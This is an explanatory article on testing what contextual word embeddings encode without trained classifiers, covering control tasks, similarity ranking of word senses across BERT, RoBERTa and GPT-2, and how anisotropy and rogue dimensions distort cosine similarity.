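# Testing what contextual word embeddings encode without training a classifier

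## Contextual embeddings, probes and what "parameter-free" means

A contextual embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in a text. The vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the word itself, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about a river and a sentence about money. Earlier word embeddings, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each word a single fixed vector. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (Storer and Zimmerman, 2026) describes this as a weakness for words with several meanings, such as "run" and "bank".

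Linguists and computer scientists study contextual embeddings to find out what a model has learned about language from its training text. They might test whether its vectors separate nouns from verbs, or the two senses of "bank". The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict such a property from the vectors. Its results are hard to interpret because the classifier also learns from labelled examples. Several methods therefore avoid the classifier and examine how similar the vectors are, which regions they occupy, or how they change when another word is removed. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2021 on BERT, which Google released in 2018, and related models. They commonly call the methods "parameter-free", a term with more than one meaning.

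### From a word to a vector at every layer

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied ambiguity using the sentences "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". A language model first cuts each sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a stored vector for each token. At this stage, called layer 0, the vectors do not depend on context. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which used embeddings from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, notes that a layer-0 vector in that model depends only on the word's identity.

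Each later layer takes the previous layer's output and updates the vector at every position. Most of the mixing happens in attention heads, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes as sets of matrices that transform token vectors according to their linguistic context. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, Llama-3.2-3B has 28 and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Each occurrence of "bank" has a vector at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which to use. The choice matters because Scott and colleagues found that, in all three models, two uses of an ambiguous word differ most in the middle layers and then become somewhat more similar.

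Models also differ in which words can affect a vector. An encoder, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, computes each vector from the context on both sides. In a decoder, such as GPT or Llama, the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). In the river sentence, a decoder therefore computes its vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone, because "river" comes later. In the other sentence, "deposit" and "money" also come after "bank". Scott and colleagues' three models are all decoders, so for this pair any distance between the two "bank" vectors reflects the sentences' different openings and cannot reflect the words that settle the meaning. Storer and Zimmerman use RoBERTa, where later words can change the vectors of earlier ones. They feed it a sentence one word at a time, recompute the embeddings after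 each addition, and track how the vector of an earlier word moves.

### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Comparing two embeddings takes a measure of closeness. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, $\|a-b\|$.

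RoBERTa's base model uses 768 coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Let a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (6, 8). The cosine similarity of a and b is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and their Euclidean distance is √2, about 1.41. The vector c points the same way as a and is twice as long, so its cosine similarity to a is exactly 1, while its Euclidean distance from a is 5. The nearest neighbour of a is therefore c by cosine similarity but b by Euclidean distance. Because cosine similarity ignores vector length, the choice of measure alone can change the result of a test built on nearest neighbours.

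### How a trained probe works

Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the formal version of the standard procedure. For parts of speech it goes as follows:

1. Take a language model and freeze its weights.
2. Run annotated sentences through it and store the vector of each word at one layer, together with the word's tag (noun, verb and so on).
3. Train a classifier to predict the tag from the vector.
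4. Measure its accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as $\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$. Here h is the embedding, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. With 768 coordinates and 45 possible tags, W alone has 34,560 entries. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more non-linear layers between the embedding and the output, so it can find properties that no weighted sum of the coordinates would reveal. With both kinds of probe, researchers have taken high accuracy as evidence that the embeddings encode the property.

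### The attribution problem and control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the embeddings encode the property being tested. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights and a large labelled dataset may instead have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can learn to map the embedding of "walk" to the tag "verb" from the word's identity alone, without using its role in the sentence.

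Their remedy is a control task. The experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the corpus accordingly, so every "walk" might be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with which word, and it can do no better than chance on words absent from its training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

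Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not help. On a second task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the same type of MLP did slightly better with random labels than with real ones (93.0% against 92.3%).

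The correction can change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Researchers still use control tasks on newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning steps would work when patched into another run. States from early positions in the chain work more often than those from late positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same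 position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers studied had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks. It tested a probe that works through prompts, which reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly tagged words, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that an embedding cannot contain information about random labels. But an embedding does carry the identity of its word, which alone determines the control label. Low selectivity may therefore show that word identity is easy to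 read from the embedding, as well as that the probe is good at memorising.

### Why a flexible enough probe can always succeed

Hewitt and Liang also warned more generally that when an embedding preserves everything in its input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) developed this into a proof in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let S be the sentence, R its embeddings, T the linguistic property and I mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The model computes R from S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences share the same embeddings, S can also be computed from R, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The two amounts are then equal, so BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

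In 2020, the uniqueness of embeddings was still an assumption, though a mild one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for decoders with standard random initialisation and training, different prompts lead to different final vectors with probability one. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. Given the vectors of every position at one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

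Pimentel and colleagues therefore regard the choice between "the embeddings encode it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy, and consider the most accurate probe the best. Their own experiments show why few researchers stop there. In theory, BERT's embeddings must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fixed word vectors do, but in practice the probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages, because they had too little training data to extract everything that was there. The difference between embeddings is how easily a given method can extract the information, and in 2020 Pimentel and colleagues knew of hardly any attempt to define that ease. A method that trains nothing is a strict test of it, because it finds only what already shows in the positions of the vectors.

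### Three meanings of "parameter-free"

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) defines parameter-free probing as the direct analysis of a model's representations without additional learned parameters. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) uses the term in much the same way, and Belinkov writes of a "parameter-less probing classifier". All three definitions concern weights fitted by optimisation. A method can meet them and still need labels for the task or require the researcher to make choices, although the term can suggest otherwise.

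Labels matter because a method can memorise them without fitting any weights. Pimentel and colleagues describe a "probe" that looks up each word in the labelled training data and returns the tag it had there, or the most common tag if the word is new. It has no learned parameters, yet it is the best possible solution to a control task. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) therefore attributes the problems with probes to the training set, and calls for tests that need neither a training set nor a trainable model.

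The table applies the three meanings to the main methods. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (Gessler and Schneider, 2021) uses similarity ranking, which orders stored uses of a word by their similarity to a new use. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) groups labelled embeddings into non-overlapping regions. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much a word's embedding changes when another word is hidden.

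| Method | No fitted weights? | No task labels? | No free choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | Yes | Labels only for scoring | No |
| DirectProbe | Yes, with a qualification | No, labels define the groups | No |
| Perturbed Masking | Yes | Labels for scoring, plus one hint | No |

DirectProbe does run an optimiser to check whether a flat boundary can separate two groups. The optimiser searches for the boundary's weights, but the method records only whether such a boundary exists and never uses the weights to predict anything. When Wu and colleagues build dependency trees with Perturbed Masking, they take the main word of each sentence, its grammatical root, from the human annotation. They gave their baselines the same help. Similarity ranking guards against memorising by comparing a word only with other uses of the same word, so recognising the word does not help.

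No method has a "yes" in the last column. Gessler and Schneider chose the last layer, cosine similarity, the top 50 results and two particular corpora, and left out senses with fewer than five stored examples. Zhou and Srikumar chose Euclidean distance between group averages. Words that the tokeniser splits also need a rule. Llama's tokeniser cuts "corkscrew" into three pieces, and *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* kept the vector of the last one. Zhou and Srikumar average the pieces. Wu and colleagues average over the pieces when they measure the effect on a split word, but use only the first piece when they measure a split word's effect on other words.

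Fixed choices, such as the distance measure, can change a result as much as a trained classifier can. Zhou and Srikumar object to trained probes partly because the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8 points between training runs. When Wu and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with a difference in predicted probabilities, the accuracy of their trees fell by about 6 points on one test set and 8 on the other. A fixed choice gives the same result every time, so its effect goes unnoticed unless someone tries the alternatives.

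The phrase "direct probe" is also ambiguous. DirectProbe is Zhou and Srikumar's method, which *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) groups with Perturbed Masking under "classifier-free probing". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) instead describes researchers as "directly" probing a model's knowledge when they give it crafted prompts, such as sentences with a blank to fill, and examine its answers. That procedure also trains no classifier, but it tests the model's outputs and doesn't compare embeddings.

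## Ranking uses of a word by similarity

If a model's embeddings capture the two senses of "bank", two uses about rivers should be more similar to each other than either is to a use about money. To test this, the researcher takes one use of a word, ranks stored uses of the same word by their cosine similarity to it, and counts how many near the top share its sense. Gessler and Schneider developed this version of the test in 2021 to study rare senses, which earlier tests based on nearest neighbours could easily miss.

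### Sense disambiguation by nearest neighbours

Word sense disambiguation means choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a given sentence. The senses usually come from WordNet, a database of English with more than 200,000 pairs of words and senses. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) can choose the sense without fitting any weights. It stores the embedding of every labelled use, finds the k stored uses closest to a new one, and assigns the most common sense among them.

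Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues ranked uses of a word by similarity with BERT and two older models, ELMo and Flair, in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019). They compared a word only with stored uses of the same lemma, or dictionary form, so "danced" and "dancing" both count as "dance". They measured closeness by cosine distance, and for BERT they joined the vectors of the last four layers end to end.

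Two of their test sets, SensEval-2 and SensEval-3, come with their own labelled training sentences. Using only the single nearest neighbour, BERT scored 76.1 on the first and 78.6 on the second. Always guessing a word's most frequent sense gives 54.8 and 59.0, and the best earlier system, a trained neural network, had reached 66.9 and 73.4. ELMo scored 67.6 and 70.7, and Flair slightly less. (These are F1 scores, which equal accuracy when a system answers every item.)

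BERT did worse on two test sets that have no training sentences of their own. For these, the stored uses came from SemCor, a general corpus labelled with WordNet senses, or from WordNet's definitions. BERT's best scores were 81.2 and 60.9, compared with 90.6 and 71.4 for the best trained system. SemCor has about 7 examples for each sense of a word, while the SensEval-3 training set has about 33. Wiedemann and colleagues conclude that when examples are scarce, the closest stored use is more likely to resemble the new one in some way other than sense. They add that the senses may be separable without forming round clusters, and that kNN cannot learn which aspects of the vectors matter.

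Voting causes another problem for rare senses, because a common sense has many stored uses and can fill a large neighbourhood by number alone. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore capped k at the number of stored examples of the word's rarest sense. If that sense has one example, only one neighbour votes, whatever k the experimenter sets. The cap averaged 2.75 in SensEval-2 and 7.63 in SensEval-3, so raising k from 10 to 1,000 changed the scores by half a point at most.

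In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) averaged the BERT vectors of all SemCor uses of a sense into one centroid, then gave each new use the sense of the nearest centroid. This avoids a vote, since each sense has only one centroid, however common it is. The method scored 71.1, compared with 70.1 for the same procedure with ELMo and 64.8 for guessing the most frequent sense.

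Both approaches score each use as either right or wrong. Suppose four of a use's ten nearest neighbours have the right sense and five share a wrong one. A kNN classifier then scores zero for that use, just as it would if none of the ten had the right sense. A model could therefore bring the uses of a rare sense fairly close together without raising its score.

### Gessler and Schneider's procedure

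Similarity ranking keeps the neighbours and drops the vote:

1. Take a corpus with labelled senses and divide it into a large database and a smaller set of queries.
2. Run a query sentence through the model and keep the last-layer vector of the target word.
3. Compute the same vector for every use of that lemma in the database.
4. Sort the stored uses by cosine similarity to the query, highest first.
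5. At each cutoff from 1 to 50, calculate the share of results so far that have the query's sense. Average the 50 shares.

The share at a given cutoff k is called precision at k. The sense labels are used only in this last step, so they cannot influence the order of the results.

Gessler and Schneider ran the test on two corpora. OntoNotes supplied nouns and verbs, with 229,989 stored uses and 50,395 queries. The Pattern Dictionary of English Prepositions (PDEP) supplied 48 common prepositions, with 33,090 stored uses and 8,020 queries. They had first tried SemCor, but its labels often seemed inconsistent, which made the results hard to interpret. A mislabelled stored use counts as a retrieval error, however good the embedding is. The compilers of OntoNotes had merged WordNet's finer senses until annotators agreed well enough.

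They then sorted the queries into four buckets, by whether the lemma has at least 500 uses in the database and whether at least a quarter of those uses have the query's sense. For each bucket, they give the scores of a random ranking and an "oracle" ranking, which puts every use with the right sense ahead of the rest.

### A worked example

One OntoNotes query contains the words "pressure to pull off another million before lunch". The annotators gave "pull" the sense "commit, do", which accounts for only 5 of its 78 stored uses. BERT's top two results have other senses, the first about pulling someone off phones for more training and the second about pulling in wealth. The five uses with the right sense rank 3, 4, 5, 6 and 41.

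The score is the average of precision over all 50 cutoffs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}P(k)$$

| Cutoffs | Right results so far | Sum of precisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 4/6 = 2.10 |
| 7–40 | 4 | 7.31 |
| 41–50 | 5 | 1.10 |

The total is 10.52, so the score is 10.52 / 50 = 0.21. A perfect ranking has the five right uses at ranks 1 to 5, so its precision is 1 at the first five cutoffs and 5/k at each later cutoff k. Its total is 16.08 and its score is 0.32. A random ranking has an expected precision of 5/78, or 0.06, at every cutoff.

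In information retrieval, "average precision" normally means something else. It averages precision only over the ranks where a right result appears:

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac13+\frac24+\frac35+\frac46+\frac5{41}\right)=0.44$$

Under the normal definition, a perfect ranking always scores 1. Gessler and Schneider's version gives a lower score because it also counts the 34 cutoffs from 7 to 40, where no new right result appears and precision falls from 0.57 to 0.10. Even a perfect ranking scores below 1 on their version, because no right uses are left after the fifth result. Their scores should therefore be compared with the oracle's score, and not with the "mean average precision" of studies that use the normal definition.

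Their version also puts most of the weight on the top of the list. The use at rank 41 adds only 0.004 to the score, but would have added 0.041 at rank 7.

The same query shows how much a kNN classifier's result depends on k. With one neighbour, the classifier gets "pull" wrong, and with five it gets it right by three votes. With 50 neighbours, the right sense has five votes and would lose unless the other 45 were spread over at least twelve senses.

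### Rare senses in seven models

Gessler and Schneider tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet, ALBERT (a version of BERT with far fewer parameters) and compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the results for the hardest bucket, which contains senses that make up less than a quarter of their lemma's uses, for lemmas with fewer than 500 uses. Scores are percentages. The "tuned" columns are from the fine-tuning experiment described below.

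| | OntoNotes | OntoNotes, tuned | PDEP | PDEP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 11.55 | 11.55 | 11.56 | 11.56 |
| Perfect ranking | 82.02 | 82.02 | 96.41 | 96.41 |
| BERT | 41.60 | 43.42 | 59.59 | 60.37 |
| ALBERT | 40.44 | 39.26 | 56.53 | 53.75 |
| RoBERTa | 32.87 | 37.87 | 39.84 | 48.99 |
| XLNet | 28.72 | 37.53 | 35.76 | 49.46 |
| GPT-2 | 18.34 | 18.12 | 21.75 | 21.53 |

Every model beats the random ranking, although none was trained to tell senses apart. To make the two corpora comparable, the scores below are given as shares of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one. On OntoNotes, BERT covers 43% of that distance, RoBERTa 30% and GPT-2 10%. On prepositions, the figures are 57%, 33% and 12%. The compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa mostly score a few points below the originals.

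The differences are much smaller for common senses. When a sense makes up at least a quarter of a lemma's uses, and the lemma has 500 or more uses in OntoNotes, BERT scores 88.53, RoBERTa 88.37 and GPT-2 82.74, while a random ranking scores 76.08. About five in six OntoNotes queries involve a common sense, so a single average over all queries would have hidden most of the study's findings.

RoBERTa's result surprised Gessler and Schneider because the model has the same architecture as BERT, was trained on about ten times as much text, and does better on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. They infer that results on such benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model's vectors represent word senses.

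### What light fine-tuning changes

Gessler and Schneider briefly trained the weaker models on another task to see whether these models held more sense information than the ranking had shown. They added a linear layer to each model and trained the whole model on 100 to 2,500 words from STREUSLE, a corpus labelled with broad categories of meaning called supersenses. Then they repeated the ranking with the updated embeddings.

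Tuning improved BERT by less than two points. RoBERTa gained 5 points on OntoNotes and 9 on PDEP, and XLNet gained about 9 and 14. GPT-2 and ALBERT got slightly worse. The table shows each model's best result from five amounts of training data, so it slightly overstates the gains. But RoBERTa improved on OntoNotes with every amount, and it scored highest there with only 250 labelled words. Among lemmas with 500 or more uses, the tuned RoBERTa overtook the tuned BERT on rare OntoNotes senses, 53.65 to 49.81.

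Training on a few hundred labels for broad categories is unlikely to teach a model the rare senses of individual verbs. RoBERTa's vectors probably already distinguished many of those senses, but raw cosine similarity did not reveal them. One possible cause is anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. A low score in the original test therefore means that a sense is hard to find by cosine similarity in that layer, though the embedding may still contain it. The tuned scores do not come from a parameter-free test, because the training changed the model itself.

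### Why GPT-2 came last

GPT-2 is a decoder, so the words after the target cannot affect the target's vector. In the "pull" query, the sense depends on "off", which comes after the target, as it does in "I can't pull it off", one of the stored uses that BERT retrieved. English verbs and prepositions usually come before their objects, so the test often requires a distinction that GPT-2 cannot yet make at the target. This should affect nouns less, because their adjectives come first, but Gessler and Schneider report results for nouns and verbs together.

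*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) compared sentences that begin with the same words and end differently. A decoder produces identical vectors for the shared opening, because each vector depends only on the current word and those before it. When the researchers gave the model each sentence twice and took the opening's vectors from the second copy, similarity did distinguish the sentences, because the second copy follows the whole of the first. Feeding GPT-2 every OntoNotes sentence twice would show how much of its low score comes from missing context.

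Gessler and Schneider used the last layer of every model, which may also have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. A decoder's last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word. Scott and colleagues found that the cosine distance between two senses in GPT-2 averaged 0.215 in the middle layers and 0.167 in the late ones. Gessler and Schneider chose the last layer because many practical systems use it, and because many models had shown no improvement past the middle layers in preliminary tests.

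However, a better layer would probably not close the gap. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how much smaller the angle between two uses of a word is when they share a sense than when they do not, after correcting for the similarity of random words. At each model's best layer, the difference was 18.5 degrees for BERT, 11.4 for RoBERTa and 9.6 for GPT-2. Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder with about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, reached only 16.9, which suggests that using context from both sides of a word matters more here than size.

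*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a similar result with a different cosine-based score, which falls as senses separate. GPT-2's lowest score is 0.29, in its last layer, where BERT scores 0.21, so even GPT-2's best layer separates senses less well than BERT. GPT-2's poor ranking is therefore good evidence that its vector for a word often doesn't encode the word's sense. The model may still determine the sense a word or two later, so the ranking is only weak evidence about whether GPT-2 can distinguish the senses.

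### Is RoBERTa really worse than BERT?

RoBERTa uses the context on both sides of a word, so missing context cannot explain its deficit. Another large comparison, *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2022), did not find the deficit. It tested 14 models by assigning each use of a word to the nearest averaged sense vector, much as Coenen and colleagues had done. With last-layer vectors, the base version of BERT scored 72.1 on standard test sets and RoBERTa scored 71.9.

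The two findings may both be right. Common senses dominate the running text in standard disambiguation sets, and Gessler and Schneider's scores for BERT and RoBERTa are almost equal on common senses of frequent words. Averaging may also help RoBERTa, because a centroid smooths out differences between individual sentences, while similarity ranking compares single uses and keeps those differences. If so, RoBERTa's vectors do separate senses, but other differences between sentences affect its nearest neighbours more than they affect BERT's. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

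Loureiro and colleagues also found that the last layer was not the best for any of the 14 models. Using it lowered scores more for some models than for others. The large version of XLNet scored about 68 with its last layer and 73 with its best, the seventeenth from the end. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of XLNet's poor results in the rare-sense test. That would also fit the model's large gains from fine-tuning.

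### Shared meaning or shared wording

When a word is compared only with other uses of itself, word identity can't help the ranking, but the other words in the sentence and the grammatical pattern around the target still can. A second query, from PDEP, shows why this matters. The writer takes five pills a day "but at one point I was on about 20". Here "on" means "regularly taking (a drug or medicine)", a sense found in only 14 of the 1,728 stored uses. BERT's first four results are all correct, and include people on cocaine, on sixty cigarettes a day and on heavy-duty painkillers. Six of the 14 uses appear in the top 50, where a random ranking would put 0.4 on average.

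The top three results all contain the words "I was on", so what looks like fine-grained knowledge of meaning may partly be a match in wording. The eight uses that BERT missed include "high on drugs" and "drunk on Scotch", which are close in meaning but have an adjective before "on". The fifth result, which is wrong, describes a record that "is on Chrysalis", again with "on" after a form of "to be". Gessler and Schneider conclude that BERT's ranking favored syntax in this case, perhaps because "about 20" carries so little meaning. To separate sense from wording, the database would need uses that share the pattern but not the sense, such as "I was on the train", and the test does not ensure that it has them.

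Wiedemann and colleagues found the same mixture in BERT's errors. Shared vocabulary led BERT to correctly match two sentences that place something "along the banks" of a river, a forested valley in one and flowers in the other. It also led BERT to wrongly match two sentences about a "land bank", where the annotators had given "bank" different senses. BERT also wrongly matched a grass bank that a marine used as cover with a river bank lined with guns, apparently because both sentences describe military scenes. Some of these mistakes are slight. WordNet lists a long ridge of earth and sloping land as separate senses, but either would nearly fit both the grass bank and the river bank.

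In a follow-up, Wiedemann and colleagues allowed only neighbours with the same part of speech as the query. This raised the best scores on the two test sets that had no training sentences from 81.2 to 85.3 and from 60.9 to 63.2. Without this restriction, BERT's nearest neighbour had evidently often been a noun when the query was a verb, or the reverse.

Coenen and colleagues showed that surrounding text can move a word's vector toward the wrong sense. They took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In BERT's last layer, the share of words closer to the centroid of the wrong sense rose from 2.43% in separate sentences to 8.23% in joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so the longer input alone was not the cause. The word's vector had taken on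 some of the meaning of its other occurrence, although a human reader would keep the two senses apart.

A high rank is evidence that the model represents the contexts of two uses similarly. Sense is one part of that similarity, often a large one, because a word's senses tend to occur in different constructions. For prepositions and for verbs such as "pull off", the construction and the sense are nearly the same thing, so a similarity score alone cannot show which one BERT responded to.

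### From senses to relations: the IS-A test

Researchers can also use nearest neighbours to test relations between words. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, looked at class membership, as in "an automaton is an artifact". This relation is transitive, so if a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artifact, a humanoid is an artifact.

They built the data from WordNet, which arranges noun senses in a hierarchy. For positive examples, they picked a sense at the bottom of the hierarchy, followed the path to the top, and drew three senses A, B and C from that path. Each triple gave three true pairs (A–B, B–C and A–C). For negative examples, they drew two senses from different paths and rejected the pair if either lay above the other. Every sense needed an example sentence in WordNet, which BERT used to compute the word's last-layer vector.

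Lin and Ng represented a pair by joining its two vectors end to end, and gave each test pair the label of its nearest training pair by Euclidean distance. The test set had 1,998 positive and 1,998 negative pairs. They repeated the test with three separate training sets, each about half that size, and averaged the results.

Accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 65.2% on positive pairs and 80.0% on negative pairs, so the classifier predicted "no" more often than "yes". Distance in the hierarchy made little difference up to four steps. Lin and Ng measured transitivity on the triples in which the classifier had accepted both A–B and B–C. It accepted A–C in 82.4% of them. They take the remaining 17.6% to mean that BERT cannot make logically consistent predictions.

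The classifier accepted A–C in 66.2% of all triples and in 82.4% of those where it had accepted the first two pairs, a rise of 16 points. But some rise is likely even if the classifier has not learned the relation, because the A–C pair reuses A's vector from the first pair and C's from the second.

The distance measure raises a more basic doubt. For a test pair (A, B) and a training pair (X, Y), the squared Euclidean distance between the joined vectors is

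$$\|A-X\|^2+\|B-Y\|^2$$

With this formula, the classifier copies the label of a training pair whose first word resembles A and whose second word resembles B, and never compares A with B. This can work without any information about how A and B are related. In a true pair the second word is always the more general one, while the rule for negative pairs tends to exclude very general senses, since these lie above so many others. A classifier could therefore beat 50% just by detecting when the second word is general. Lin and Ng report no baseline that would reveal this, such as a classifier given only the second word, or one that uses fixed word vectors in place of BERT's.

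Their sampling also allows a sense to appear in both training and test pairs, which would let the classifier match half of a pair exactly. Lin and Ng chose a nearest-neighbour rule to measure BERT's knowledge rather than what a more complex classifier had learned. The rule fits no weights, but it relies on 1,998 labelled pairs and handles each question separately, so its three answers about a triple can contradict each other. These inconsistencies may therefore come from the rule as much as from BERT.

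## How the shape of the embedding space distorts cosine similarity

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98, so they look almost identical. All of that similarity comes from the first coordinate, which is 10 in both. Without it, only 1 and −1 remain, and their cosine is −1. If every vector in a model has a first coordinate of about 10, 0.98 is an ordinary score for any pair and is no evidence that these two are alike.

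Contextual embeddings are often anisotropic, meaning their vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. In an isotropic model, the vectors would spread evenly over all directions, and the average cosine similarity between random pairs of words would be 0. This average is the usual measure of anisotropy.

### Measurements from 2019 and since

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen word occurrences at each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It also generally increased with depth in BERT and ELMo, although it was higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than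 in its last.

These averages change the meaning of a score. If the uses of one word had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other in an isotropic model, context would barely affect the word's vector. But if random words average 0.99, the uses of this word are less similar to each other than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each score. After this adjustment, the uses of a word were less similar in the upper layers of all three models than in the lower ones. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores, although they have few senses. Ethayarajh infers that the variety of a word's contexts, more than its number of meanings, makes its vectors differ.

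Newer models are also anisotropic, to very different degrees. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99 for 21 multilingual models, each at the layer where its languages appeared to share the most. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.618 for Qwen-3-8B, 0.346 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.205 for Mistral-7B. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be about average in Qwen but high in Mistral.

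### A few coordinates dominate the score

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In the opening example, the first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second −0.01. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. Between one and three of the 768 coordinates supplied most of the average cosine similarity. If anisotropy were a property of the whole space, all the coordinates would contribute about equally.

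Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the same coordinates also determine which pairs score higher. They removed the top contributors, recomputed every cosine, and squared the correlation between the old and new scores. A result of 1 would mean the removed coordinates had no effect on the differences between pairs, and a result of 0 would mean the old and new scores were unrelated. The table gives their results for the last layer of each model.

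| | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Squared correlation, top one removed | Squared correlation, top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |

One coordinate in XLNet's last layer has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing it makes an almost entirely different set of pairs count as similar. The fixed embeddings word2vec and GloVe have no such outliers. Their random pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.13 or less, and no coordinate contributes more than 11% of that average.

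Timkey and van Schijndel call these outliers "rogue dimensions". In the models they tested, the outliers respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 respectively for tokens elsewhere. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so the raw cosine at a given layer of these models mostly measures something the model barely uses at that layer.

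The outliers also affected some of Ethayarajh's results. With all coordinates included, uses of the same word in the upper layers of GPT-2 seemed no more alike than random words. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words at every layer, and the average cosine similarity between random words stayed at or below 0.25 in every model.

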